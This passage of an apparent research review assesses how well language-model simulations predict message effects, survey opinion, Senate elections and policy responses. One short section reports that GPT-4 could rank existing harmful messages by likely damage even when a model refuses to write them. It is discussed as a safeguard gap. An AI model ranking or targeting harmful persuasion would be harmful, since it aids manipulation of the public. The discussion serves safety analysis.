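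*Language Models as Opinion Models* (Brannon, 2025) reported better results on 28 randomised experiments. Its methods beat strong statistical baselines at predicting how effects differ between people, and training the models on news coverage from the time of the experiments raised performance to more than three times the baseline. But the gain faltered on experiments and demographic groups held out of training. A message about a new tax, aimed at a group missing from earlier trials, would also fall outside the training data.

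Behaviour is harder to predict than opinion. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) applied an automated method to 276 field experiments from the economics literature and predicted 78 percent of the outcomes correctly. The method did worse on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which are frequent subjects of public campaigns. The 78 percent measures how often the method predicted an experiment's conclusion, so it gives little indication of how well the method would estimate the size of an effect.

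Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, compared attitudes and actions within one experiment. The experiment had tested 11 climate interventions on 59,508 people in 62 countries and measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action. Li and Ji used three small language models to simulate each participant's answers and compared them with two conventional regression models fitted to human data. On a scale from 0 to 100, the language models' answers were off by 24 to 26 points per person, only slightly more than the regressions' 23 to 24. But their estimates of treatment effects were off by about 9 points, compared with 4 for the regressions, with the largest errors for action.

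In the simulations, action seems to have followed from belief. The correlation between the two was only 0.11 among real participants but 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's answers, even though the researchers asked for each answer separately. When they rewrote some interventions to argue the opposite case, the predicted effects on attitudes generally moved in the expected direction, but those on action followed no consistent pattern.

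Li and Ji also show how ordinary validation can go wrong. They picked prompts using only the control group, as a sponsor would have to do before any trial. Showing the models answers from similar respondents produced the most realistic individual answers, but it worsened the estimates of treatment effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error on action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A prompt that led the models through a psychological theory of values and norms improved the effect estimates in eight of the nine combinations, but a sponsor checking for realistic answers would not reliably have chosen it. All three models were cheap and have been overtaken by newer systems, so the size of these errors is out of date. The basic problem remains, because a survey of current opinion contains no information about the effect of a message that nobody has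 seen.

Some developers of health messages use people's ratings of a message as a substitute for measuring its effects. In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026), digital twins predicted how individual people would rate messages about giving up smoking. The best versions predicted the exact rating on a five-point scale 45 to 49 percent of the time, and the right general direction 66 to 75 percent of the time. Such predictions could help an agency discard messages that people dislike, but ratings don't measure whether the messages people like best help anyone stop smoking.

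### Ranking harmful messages

The 70-experiment study also tested whether its method could be misused, and found that GPT-4 could help identify which harmful messages were likely to do the most damage. Bickley points out that a model may refuse to write such messages but still rank existing ones. He concludes that safeguards must also cover the use of AI to rank, optimise or target harmful persuasion.

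Such a safeguard would be hard to design, because a health agency deciding which rumours to rebut first needs the same ranking as someone deciding which to spread, and both could word their requests identically. The tendency to overstate effects also offers little protection, since a person choosing the most damaging message needs only to know how the messages rank. The danger is greater where software automatically searches for the most effective intervention, or where a campaign can target particular voters with the result.

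### Training on past experiments

GPT-4 had no special training for this task. Kolluri and colleagues tried to improve on it by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the task. They assembled a dataset, SocSci210, of 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people in 210 experiments run through a US programme for survey experiments on representative samples. They trained two small open models, which they called Socrates, on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40.

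The researchers scored the models by Wasserstein distance, where zero means a perfect match with the distribution of human answers. The better Socrates model, a small fine-tuned model, averaged 0.151, and GPT-4o averaged 0.174. Before fine-tuning, the same small model scored 0.205, about the same as spreading the answers evenly over the scale (0.203). Resampling the human participants gave 0.125, which is roughly the best score to expect. Fine-tuning therefore closed most of the gap between the small model's original score and the resampling score, though it made predictions of individual answers slightly less accurate.

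The improvement was much larger when the model was trained on part of the same experiment. Given three quarters of the conditions, another Socrates-style model predicted the rest with a distance of 0.063, down from 0.219. A public agency with past trials on the same question could try this. But most messages change answers only a little, so a model could score well by repeating the answers from the other conditions without using the new message. Kolluri and colleagues scored the spread of answers, not the treatment effects, and Li and Ji's results show that one can improve while the other gets worse.

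### Forecasting the effect directly

The best current evidence on the size of effects comes from a method that doesn't simulate a population. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (November 2026), Vivalt gave models the registered plans of economics studies, nearly all randomised trials, and asked for the expected effects and a range of uncertainty. The models had no web access. To rule out memorised results, she used papers whose findings first appeared after each model's training data ended. She also searched talks and abstracts for earlier disclosures, and asked the models to report any results they recalled.

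The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the most recent model she tested, was eligible for 862 questions from 21 papers. The table gives errors in standard deviations of the outcome.

| Forecast | Median error | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 |
| Pooled earlier trials of the same kind of programme | 0.093 | 0.170 |

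(The last row comes from an older set of development studies, so the comparison is only approximate.)

The forecasts were also close to the right scale. When one forecast was 10 points higher than another, the real effect was on average about 9 points higher. The models' uncertainty estimates were also reasonable. For five of the six, the ranges meant to contain 80 percent of results contained between 75 and 83 percent, and wider ranges went with larger errors. Hewitt had called for such estimates in 2025, warning that without them people might trust some predictions too much and others too little.

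These errors are small by the standards of economics but not always small enough for predicting the effect of a message. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, a standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so Astra's median error equals about 2.7 points and its average error 4.9. The leaflets in the invented example moved support by 1 to 4 points. For the questions with known standard errors, and after removing chance variation in the trials, Astra's typical error was about 0.12 standard deviations and the typical effect about 0.20. The model can distinguish a strong programme from a weak one, but it can't reliably predict whether a leaflet will gain one point or three.

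Vivalt's sample also favours the forecasts. It includes only well-documented studies whose results she could match closely to the plan, and she notes that these may be the easiest to predict. Most of the questions concern economic programmes and incentives rather than short persuasive texts like those in the 70-experiment archive.

Even so, Vivalt's forecasts were close to the right scale, while the Stanford role-playing agents overstated effects nearly fivefold. The role-play may be part of the reason, but the two studies also differed in subject matter and models. Anthis and colleagues had already suggested asking a model to predict as an expert instead of playing a persona, to reduce overly agreeable answers. A proper test would compare the two methods on the same messages with the same model, which neither study did. For now, a city that wants to know how large an effect a leaflet will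 have has better grounds for asking a model directly than for averaging the answers of a thousand agents.

Simulated populations could still be useful if they showed which people would respond, or reduced the number of real people a trial needs. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, tested the second possibility on 12 behavioural studies and one on how partisans think the other side sees them. The twins often reproduced average effects but revealed little about which individuals differed from the average, and calibration depends on that information. Shuffling the twins' answers at random among the people in each condition would leave the average effect unchanged, but the answers would no longer help predict anyone's response. Newer models and richer personas improved some scores but did not reliably reduce the number of human participants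 needed.

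## Synthetic respondents tested against Pew's panel and the 2026 Senate elections

A sponsor may only want to know what people think now, not how they would react to a new message or policy. Two organisations that survey real people tested synthetic respondents on this task in the autumn of 2026. The Pew Research Center built digital twins and compared their answers with high-quality polls. Verasight, which sells its surveys, used synthetic respondents to forecast 14 US Senate elections. Both found the simulations less accurate than human surveys. But Pew found that synthetic respondents exaggerate the differences between groups of Americans, while Verasight found that they understate them.

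### Pew's digital twins

Smith and five colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, created twins of individuals by giving language models their profile information, then asked the twins survey questions. They conclude that such surveys estimate the public mood poorly and are especially prone to error for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Black adults are a minority, and many surveys reach few of them, but Republicans are a large share of the electorate, so rarity can't explain both results.

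The twins also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal, according to the study's chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*. Either fault could mislead the city with the congestion charge. If almost every simulated suburban driver opposes the charge when a third of the real ones support it, officials may see a conflict between suburb and centre and miss the disagreement within the suburbs.

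Pew has a stake in the outcome because its work depends on human panels. Two days before the study appeared, Deane (2026) set out Pew's policy in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*: "Real people, not machines, answer our surveys."

Pew's researchers also tried the twins on timely and topical questions, looked at how they express certainty, and compared results from different models. Verasight's earlier reports covered the same problems. In the first, *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, Morris (2025) used demographic and political facts to write a persona for each of 1,500 people who had just answered a Verasight poll, then asked several OpenAI models to answer as that person. GPT-4o-mini did best, ahead of the newer o3 and GPT-5. Its percentages for approval of Donald Trump were off by an average of 4 points, compared with 23 for the worst model.

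Morris then asked about a proposal too recent to be in the model's training data. It would limit cities' power to pass restrictive zoning rules so that developers could build more homes.

| Answer | Real respondents | Synthetic respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Limit local zoning rules | 28% | 59% |
| Keep the rules unchanged | 43% | 41% |
| Don't know | 29% | 0% |

The simulation reversed the order of the two sides. The total variation distance between the simulated and real responses was 31 points. An even split among the three answers, which a sponsor could have guessed without any data, would have been only about 10 points from the real responses.

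The missing "don't know" answers may be the more serious fault for a government. Nearly three in ten people had no view on zoning reform, and a public information campaign would most need to reach them. Verasight's later *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* compared answers on many topics and again found options that real people chose and the model almost never did.

GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, but a more elaborate system had a similar weakness. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes tests of a pipeline named THESEUS, which came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval and within 1.8 on which party people wanted to control Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. Using newer models, combining models and adding live news did not help, and some of these changes made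 the answers worse.

Increasing the number of agents from 500 to 5,000 also made almost no difference, reducing the average error from 6.8 to 6.7 points. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, the random error from drawing agents falls from about 2.2 points with 500 agents to 0.7 with 5,000. But most of the error came from the model's bias, which is the same for every agent and doesn't shrink as the sample grows. The number of simulated citizens a vendor offers, even a million, is therefore little indication of accuracy.

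### Memory or prediction

The contrast between familiar and new questions suggests that part of the apparent skill of synthetic respondents is memorization. Language models are trained on news articles and encyclopedias, which report election results and polls in great detail. If a model is asked to play a Black woman from Georgia in the 2020 election, its training data probably includes how Black women in Georgia voted. The model can give a good answer without being able to predict anything, and a sponsor could have looked the figure up. This problem, which researchers call contamination, affects a good deal of the published evidence, including a 2024 paper, cited by Morris, in which a model reproduced the 2020 presidential results by state with a correlation above 0.9.

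Contamination is difficult to rule out after the fact. Companies rarely publish their training data, and that data may include articles about a survey even if it doesn't include the survey dataset itself. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) point out in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* that larger models are more likely to repeat memorised text but also appear better at extending patterns to new cases. High accuracy on an old survey could therefore reflect either memorisation or generalisation.

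Testing a model on polls taken after its training data ends ensures that it hasn't seen the results, but it can still score well by repeating older ones. Trump's approval rating, for example, often moves by only a few points over several months, so a model that repeats last spring's figure can look accurate this autumn. The test is harder and more informative when opinion has changed or the question is new, as it usually is for a government considering a new policy.

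Elections lie somewhere in between. The result is new, but a persona that includes the voter's party or past vote reveals much of the answer, as it did with GPT-3. Verasight calls elections arguably a best case for synthetic respondents.

### Fourteen Senate races

For Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026), Morris and his co-authors Benjamin Leff and Peter Enns built a frame of 21 million population cells. They adjusted it to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures for the share of Americans who identify with each party. They then drew 1,000 personas from the frame for each of 14 states with competitive races. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol estimated the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate. The team froze the forecasts five weeks before the 3 November election and compared them with polling averages from the day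 of the freeze.

The errors are measured on the margin between the two main parties. If one candidate wins 52 percent to 48, the margin is 4 points. A forecast of 50 to 50 is off by 4 points on the margin, even though it is off by only 2 on each candidate's share.

| | Synthetic respondents | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
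| Error apart from that lean | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The third row follows from the first two. The mean squared error is the square of the average lean plus the variance of what remains, so for the synthetic forecasts

√(8.3² − 5.7²) ≈ 6.0.

About two thirds of the difference in squared error between the methods comes from the lean. Without it, the two methods are less than a point apart. One plausible cause of the lean is the frame, which its builders had fitted to the electorate that chose Trump in 2024. If some of those voters had since moved towards the Democrats, the model had to infer the shift from its training data. A shared lean is the easiest kind of error to correct, because a single real survey could reveal it.

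Fourteen races are too few to show which method is better. If the errors in different races were independent and followed a bell curve, the standard error of a root-mean-square error from n races would be roughly the error divided by √(2n). That gives 1.6 points for the synthetic forecasts and 1.2 for the polls. The 1.9-point gap between the two methods' errors is then about the size of its own standard error, 2.0 points. The real uncertainty could be larger, because errors in different states tend to go the same way, so 14 races contain less information than 14 independent trials. It could also be smaller, because both methods were tested on the same races, and surprises that affected both partly cancel in the comparison.

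The number of winners each method called correctly is even weaker evidence. The methods differ by one race, and tossing a coin for each race would give nine or more correct calls out of 14 about 21 percent of the time.

The comparison also slightly favors polling averages, because pooling many surveys reduces both random error and the quirks of individual pollsters. A sponsor with a question no one has polled would be choosing between a simulation and a single new survey. In a close race, a poll of 1,000 people has a standard error of about 3.2 points on the margin. Combining that with the error of the averages gives roughly 7.1 points, which is closer to the simulation's 8.3.

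Verasight scored both methods against the preliminary returns *The New York Times* reported two days after the election. As of early December, it does not appear to have rescored them against final results. Late-counted votes could change each method's error and, in a very close race, the number of winners it called correctly.

Verasight also profits when customers prefer human surveys. Its researchers designed the synthetic pipeline that performed worse, and a company selling simulated voters might have built a better one. The test has some protection against bias because the forecasts predate the votes and other people counted the ballots. The result also doesn't make a strong case for polling.

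The team also generated answers to several questions from the 2026 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey that had not yet published its results. Those results will provide a second out-of-sample test, which should be more useful to most sponsors because governments more often want to know what people think of an issue than whom they will elect.

### Groups too far apart or too close together

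Verasight compared groups of its synthetic voters with the same groups in CNN's Voter Poll. The simulated groups leaned in broadly the right directions, with a correlation of 0.79, but the differences between them were too small. Errors were largest among young voters, people who had not voted in 2024, and independents who lean towards neither party. In THESEUS, the model had also pulled each group towards an even split, so its figures were off by 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans.

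Pew found the opposite, as did Verasight itself in 2025. Morris reported that 85 percent of synthetic Black respondents disapproved of Trump, compared with 70 percent of real ones.

How a builder collects answers could explain much of the disagreement. Morris's 2025 prompt asked the model for the response that was "most likely given the question and persona". The Senate study used probabilities. Suppose a model correctly estimates, from location alone, that an inner-city resident has a 60 percent chance of supporting the congestion charge and a suburban resident a 35 percent chance.

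| How the builder collects answers | Inner city | Suburbs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer from each agent | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Average of the probabilities | 60% | 35% | 25 points |
| Average, if the model is too unsure | 55% | 42.5% | 12.5 points |

In the first row, the model has perfect information, but the simulated city is far more divided than the real one. Real personas include more than a place of residence, so some suburban agents would be in favour and the exaggeration would be milder. The last row moves each probability halfway to 50 percent, as a model that avoids extreme probabilities might, and this makes the city look more united than it is. One would expect near-universal answers like those Pew found if each agent gave only its most likely response.

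The choice of question probably matters too. In a Senate election, almost all Democrats vote for one candidate and almost all Republicans for the other, so a simulation can exaggerate that division only slightly but can understate it by a lot. On most other subjects, the parties' views overlap, and a model that relies on stereotypes will exaggerate their differences.

There is good evidence that models rely on party cues. Shor and colleagues compared 18 models' answers with responses to the Cooperative Election Study across a broad set of policy issues. On every issue, the models leaned heavily on the party named in the persona and showed much less sign of using the person's other characteristics accurately. This would also help explain why the Senate forecasts went wrong for independents and non-voters, whose personas offer no firm party cue.

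Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, used 28 models and 52 attitude questions from the General Social Survey to measure how much of the variation in answers a single scale, such as left to right, could account for. Among real people that share is limited, because many voters combine views that party activists would consider incompatible. According to the paper, synthetic respondents' opinions are not related to one another in the way real people's are. In the Stanford interview study, the demographic agents' attitudes followed ideology about twice as closely as their human counterparts' did.

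This doesn't prove that the method of collecting answers caused the difference, because Verasight also changed its models, questions and personas between 2025 and 2026. It would cost little to ask the same agents the same questions and collect their answers both ways, which would show how much of the difference comes from the method. Until someone does that, a sponsor can't assume that a simulated division is too large or too small, and no standard correction will work for both errors.

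### Small groups

Shor and colleagues found that synthetic respondents were substantially less accurate for less common groups, such as Black Republicans. Vendors and some researchers hope that synthetic respondents will be most useful for people like these, whom surveys rarely reach. Being Black and being Republican suggest opposite political leanings, so a model that relies on typical members of each group has little basis for predicting the views of someone who belongs to both, and it misses the variation within each group. A party that used it to learn what Black Republicans want might learn only what the model associates with Black voters, or with Republicans.

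According to Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, subgroup errors in the company's first study averaged about 10 points and could reach 30 for the smallest subgroups. Some of that error is probably noise in the human data. A group that makes up 2 percent of a 1,500-person survey has 30 members, and a percentage based on 30 people has a standard error of up to 9 points. With so few real respondents, a sponsor also can't tell whether the simulated ones are accurate.

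### The same facts in a different order

Shor and colleagues found that changing only the order of the facts about each respondent in the prompt, while keeping their wording the same, could move the estimate of national opinion by ten points or more. People are also sensitive to how a survey asks a question, but a synthetic survey adds the wording of the instructions and the persona, which has no counterpart in a human interview. For the city, a ten-point shift could turn a majority for the charge into a majority against it, and the officials would have no reason to prefer one order to the other.

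The draft dates from January 2026, and newer models may be steadier. Larger models generally did better, but Shor and colleagues did not see enough improvement over time to suggest that the problems will disappear as models develop.

Political scientists had already warned about instability in the first wave of this research. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT answer as respondents to the American National Election Studies. The average answers were close to the real ones, but individual answers varied too little, which would make a researcher overconfident in any result. The relationships between people's characteristics and their opinions were also often wrong, so a city that wanted to know whether age or car ownership explains opposition to the charge could have been misled by a simulation that got the overall level of opposition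 right. Shor and colleagues say later work has generally cited the paper as an example of how well models reproduce overall opinion.

Bisbee and colleagues also found that the same prompt gave different results over a three-month period. Developers update their models, sometimes without changing the name, so a sponsor who simulates public opinion every month may see support for a policy fall by four points even though no voter has changed their mind. A human panel also drifts as members leave or get used to the questions, but the pollster can measure these effects.

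Builders can detect some instability without any human data. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) proposes three inexpensive checks for deciding whether to use a simulation at all. The first is to rerun old prompts after each minor update and see whether the answers stay about the same. The second is to see whether the model's answers for groups are consistent with its answer for the whole population. If simulated Democrats support a policy at 70 percent and simulated Republicans at 30, the answer for an average voter should fall between the two, so 75 percent would be inconsistent. The third is to compare the differences between groups with what knowledgeable people expect. A simulation could pass all three checks and still be wrong, but one that fails isn't worth the expense of a full validation.

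### Richer data and imperfect polls

Supporters of synthetic respondents can fairly object that many of these tests used personas with little detail. *Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI* (2026) asked models to predict people's earnings and how much money they would want to give up various goods. Rich information beyond demographics significantly improved accuracy, and fine-tuning and retrieving relevant data improved it further. Changing the prompting strategy helped only marginally. The Stanford interviews also raised accuracy on ordinary survey questions by about ten points over a simple guess.

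But giving the model more information does not always help. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* gave GPT-5 official records of whether people had voted and their real answer to a related attitude question, and had it reason before answering. This was intended as a best case, but the results still did not consistently match the survey, and the extra information sometimes reduced accuracy. When Morris showed the model 50 real respondents' answers to the question it had to predict, the average error rose from 4 to 6 points.

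Calibrating with a small human sample is a more dependable remedy, as *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* argues, but the sponsor still has to survey people.

Vendors report better results than any of these. StatSocial's *The proof behind the panel*, a brochure for a digital-twin product, reports an average error of 3.3 points over more than 40 studies, compared with 5 to 6 for typical online opt-in panels. It measures that error against published benchmarks, which may have been in a model's training data. Its example from the 2024 presidential election puts Trump at 49.2 percent and Kamala Harris at 49.1, each 0.7 points from the actual result. But the two errors go in opposite directions, so the error in the margin, which is the figure comparable to Verasight's, is 1.4 points.

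The defenders are right that human polls also have serious problems. Anyone can join an opt-in panel, usually for small payments, and many members are not who they say they are. Pew's president, Michael Dimock, writes in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* (Pew Research Center, 2026) that fake respondents, some run by AI, have become harder to remove and particularly distort estimates for young people and Hispanic adults. Pew's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested several ways of removing them. Trap questions and an automated screening service improved the data somewhat, but matching respondents to the voter file did not reduce error. A cheap opt-in poll may therefore already contain synthetic respondents, and a simulation that is more accurate than the poll is not necessarily close to real opinion.

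Dimock also explains why elections are a hard test for surveys. Polls measure attitudes to issues well and candidate preferences fairly well, but election polls must also predict who will vote, and people are bad at predicting their own behaviour. Turnout is especially hard to predict in midterms. The Senate comparison therefore favoured synthetic respondents, but the polls still did slightly better. Their lead is likely to be wider on a new policy question, where pollsters don't have to forecast turnout and the model has no voting history to draw on.

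## Simulating how people would behave under a new policy

A city that introduces a congestion charge needs to know how many people will stop driving into the centre, and support for the charge is a poor guide to that. In *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026), who all work at the consulting firm PwC, compared a simulation with records of where people went during the Covid-19 pandemic. They present the pandemic as a test case for a general method of predicting responses to policies. Despite its name, their "social digital twin" is a simulated population with invented personas.

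### From a lockdown to a number of visits

The simulation has ten personas meant to reflect the population of the United Arab Emirates. One is Emirati and nine are expatriates, with various occupations and a low, medium or high perception of risk. The agents learn about government policy only through the stringency index of the Oxford Covid-19 Government Response Tracker, which combines closures and other containment measures into a score from 0 to 100.

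For each date, the software prompts Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small Google model, with the persona, the date and the stringency. The model returns six probabilities, one for each kind of place in Google's mobility reports. The software then averages each probability over the ten agents.

These averages aren't yet predictions, because Google reported something different: the percentage change in activity since January and early February 2020. A calibration layer converts one into the other:

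predicted change = α × average probability + β.

If α were 100 and β were −80, for example, a 0.5 probability of going to work would become a 30 percent fall in workplace visits. Each kind of place has its own α and β, and the software cuts off predictions beyond set limits. It fitted the values to data from April 2020 to March 2021. The test period began in October 2021.

Koaik and colleagues compared the results with those from gradient boosting, a standard statistical method that combines many small decision trees. They gave this model the stringency index for the same day and for up to four weeks earlier. The table gives root-mean-square errors in percentage points.

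| Kind of place | Gradient boosting | Social digital twin |
|---|---|---|
| Retail and recreation | 23.2 | 14.4 |
| Grocery and pharmacy | 28.3 | 45.7 |
| Parks | 28.1 | 18.9 |
| Transit stations | 38.7 | 52.6 |
| Workplaces | 70.5 | 7.6 |
| Residential | 6.1 | 15.4 |
| Average | 32.5 | 25.8 |

Overall, the twin's average error is 20.7 percent lower than the baseline's, but all of that advantage comes from workplaces. Without them, the twin's average error is 29.4 points, compared with 24.9 for the baseline.

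The baseline's workplace error of 70 points is also suspiciously large. Decision trees predict values within the range of their training data, so an error that size would mean that workplace visits had moved very far from anything in the first year of the pandemic. A fault in the baseline seems more likely. Koaik and colleagues also list a simpler baseline that predicts tomorrow will be like today, but they report no result for it. It might have been hard to beat, because habits change slowly. The test covers only ten dates.

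### What the agents add to the calibration

Without calibration, the error rises from 25.8 to 78.3, and Koaik and colleagues conclude that calibration is essential. But the raw probabilities and Google's percentages are on different scales, so part of the increase comes from the mismatch in units. The comparison also doesn't show how much the agents contribute.

To find that out, one would keep the calibration and remove the agents. The personas stay the same from day to day, so only the date and the stringency index change in the prompts. Suppose the average probability of going to work, p, falls in a straight line as the stringency S rises, so that p = a − bS. After calibration, the prediction is

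α(a − bS) + β = (αa + β) − αbS.

This is another straight line in S, and the city could have fitted it directly to the index without a language model. The agents can improve on such a line only if their response to stringency is curved or the model contains useful information about the date. Koaik and colleagues did not test a line fitted to the index alone.

Splitting the data by time kept later outcomes out of the calibration. But Google released Gemini in 2025 and probably trained it on a great deal of writing about the pandemic, so the test is not out-of-sample for the model itself. Koaik and colleagues acknowledge that a model's knowledge may introduce anachronisms.

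There is some evidence that the personas matter. The error was 29.9 points when all the personas were the same and 32.2 with only one persona, which is four to six points higher than with varied personas. These differences are modest for a test on ten dates, and averaging ten answers also removes some of the random variation in a single answer.

Koaik and colleagues then asked what would have happened on 15 April 2020 under different rules. The agents' stay-at-home rate was 73 percent at a stringency of 60, 93 percent at the actual level of 90, and 95 percent at 100. The rate rose with stringency, as expected, but almost any rising curve would show the same order, and the date falls within the calibration period. Nobody knows how many people would have stayed at home that day under looser rules. The researchers describe the result as evidence of plausibility, not of cause and effect.

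### Basic income, renovations and petrol cars

*AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a far more elaborate system, built at Tsinghua University in Beijing. It can run more than 10,000 agents, which have emotions, needs and friends and move around a city with roads and bus timetables. Its firms set wages and prices, its government taxes income, and its banks pay interest.

To study basic income, Piao and colleagues ran the simulated economy twice with agents matched to the population of Texas. In one run, every agent received $1,000 a month from step 96. Over the next 24 steps, these agents spent more and scored lower on a standard depression questionnaire. Piao and colleagues consider this similar to the results of a real trial in Texas, and say that the similarity validates the simulation.

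The real trial gave 1,000 low-income adults in two states $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. Spending rose, but Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Income Affect Health?* that stress improved only briefly and that mental health was no better after the first year. The simulated comparison seems to cover two years, since a companion paper equates the whole run with ten years. A lasting fall in depression in the simulation would therefore contradict the trial.

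Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) report in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that the trial also reduced labour market participation by 4.1 percentage points and that participants worked one to two hours less a week. Whether people would work less is perhaps the most disputed question about basic income, but AgentSociety isn't well suited to answering it because it doesn't model unemployment or wage negotiations, as Piao and colleagues acknowledge. The simulation also paid everyone, which could raise prices throughout the economy, whereas the trial paid too few people to show such an effect.

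The companion paper, *Exploring Large Language Model Agents for Piloting Social Experiments* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025), includes a stricter test. It simulates nine days around Hurricane Dorian in Columbia, South Carolina, and compares the simulated number of visits with a private dataset that was not on the open web. The average error was 12.7 percent. But the simulation treats 31 August to 2 September 2019 as the days of landfall, and Dorian did not make landfall in North Carolina until 6 September. Those earlier days were the Labor Day weekend, so the holiday may explain some of the fall in visits in the real data.

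In a Dutch study, *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agents*, Xia, Horian and colleagues (2026) tried to represent what makes a policy hard for people to act on. They used a survey of 1,068 tenants about energy-saving renovations. Each persona had one of seven types of barrier, such as fear of a higher rent, and one of five types of expected benefit, such as a warmer home. The model also accounted for the effort and uncertainty involved before answering on a five-point scale.

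These personas reduced GPT-3.5's average error from 1.48 to 1.09 points, and the reasoning step reduced it to 1.03. Fine-tuning smaller models brought the error down to 0.87 at best, and the highest share of exactly correct answers was 37.0 percent. But 36.0 percent of all answers were "neutral", and choosing "neutral" every time would give an average error of about 0.91, calculated from the published distribution of answers. The best model was barely better than that, and GPT-3.5 was worse even with the full persona. The models also predicted only what tenants say they care or worry about, not whether they agree to a renovation.

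Torkayesh, Offermann and colleagues (2026), in *From Survey Personas to LLM Agents*, simulated how support for a ban on new petrol and diesel cars in Germany from 2035 might change over time. They turned 514 survey respondents into agents with 57 attributes each. In each of 16 rounds, one for each quarter from early 2025, they gave GPT-4o mini the agent's earlier answers and the current level of support in Germany and in the agent's state. The model then generated a new support rating from 1 to 6. In some runs, they also gave it descriptions of events such as a rise in electricity prices or protests against the ban.

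Support drifted upwards even when nothing happened. With German prompts and a neutral summary of each person, most agents that started in the middle of the scale ended at 6. With English prompts and a neutral summary, they were spread more evenly between 4 and 6. One agent stayed at 6 throughout when the summary emphasised its concern about the climate, but fell to 4 in the third round with the neutral summary. Torkayesh and colleagues did not compare the simulated changes with later polls, though several of the simulated quarters had already passed. The drift may reflect the model and the prompts more than German drivers' views.

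### Why behaviour is harder to predict than opinion

People often don't do what they say they will. A driver may intend to take the bus and then oversleep, or find that it doesn't run late enough. A survey that measures intentions accurately can therefore still give a poor forecast of traffic. Simulations with language models can fail to reproduce this gap. In their climate study, Li and Ji found that simulated action followed belief too closely.

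Other simulations may contain the same exaggerated link between attitudes and behaviour. In a newer version of AgentSociety, six research teams designed campaigns to persuade 200 agents in a simulated Beijing to travel in less polluting ways. The campaigns that most strengthened the agents' environmental norms also cut their emissions the most. Piao and colleagues interpret this as evidence that strengthening norms is an important way to change behaviour. But the same system generates both the attitudes and the journeys, and the study has no data on real people exposed to the campaigns.

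Some simulations treat an intention as an action. In *An Infectious Disease Spread Simulation Based on Large Language Model Decision Making*, Khaokaew, Xue and colleagues (2026) simulated influenza-like outbreaks in San Francisco and Atlanta. They asked language models how likely a person with certain characteristics would be to get tested and report symptoms, and required a final answer of yes or no. When an agent with that profile falls ill, the simulation draws one of these answers, and a yes starts the reporting process. The researchers note that a construction worker without paid leave may be less likely to report an illness. Reporting could mean lost wages for a real worker, a consequence that doesn't apply to the model answering the question.

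A new policy may also have no precedent. Koaik and colleagues suggest using their method for congestion charges, with the price as the policy signal and traffic counts as the data for calibration. In the pandemic, governments changed their rules repeatedly, so there were many levels of stringency from which to estimate α and β. A city that has never charged drivers has data for only one price, zero. If the agents' average probability of driving at that price is 0.6 and the real count is 60,000 cars, the calibration must satisfy

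0.6α + β = 60,000.

Suppose a city predicts the number of cars as α times the agents' probability of driving, plus β. If that probability is 0.6 without a charge and the city counts 60,000 cars, an α of 100,000 with a β of zero fits perfectly, and so does an α of 50,000 with a β of 30,000. If the charge lowers the probability to 0.4, the first pair predicts 40,000 cars and the second 50,000. The city can't tell from its own data which pair is right. It could borrow values from another place with a charge, but the forecast would then depend on how similar the two places are.

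A simulation of a congestion charge is hard to check even after the charge begins, because nobody can observe the same city without it. If traffic falls by 15 percent while fuel prices are rising, the charge may have caused only part of the fall. Officials could compare the city with similar ones that have no charge, but that would still give them only a few cases. A leaflet is easier to study because the city can send it to some residents and not others.

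A policy's outcome also depends on the environment in which people act, including physical limits, prices, institutions, enforcement and the information that reaches them. Suppose 3,000 drivers decide to take the bus, but the buses have room for only 1,000 more passengers. Some will return to their cars, and the emptier roads may attract other drivers. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that many simulations leave out these effects. If a policy works by changing part of the environment and the simulation represents that change only as a sentence in a prompt, it may miss a real effect or produce a false one.

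AgentSociety partly addresses this objection because its roads and buses follow rules outside the language model. But a detailed environment can still lack the part that matters for a particular policy, as with basic income, where the labour market is missing. Li and Tao also warn that results can depend on technical choices, such as the order in which agents act.

### When the rules or the forecast change behaviour

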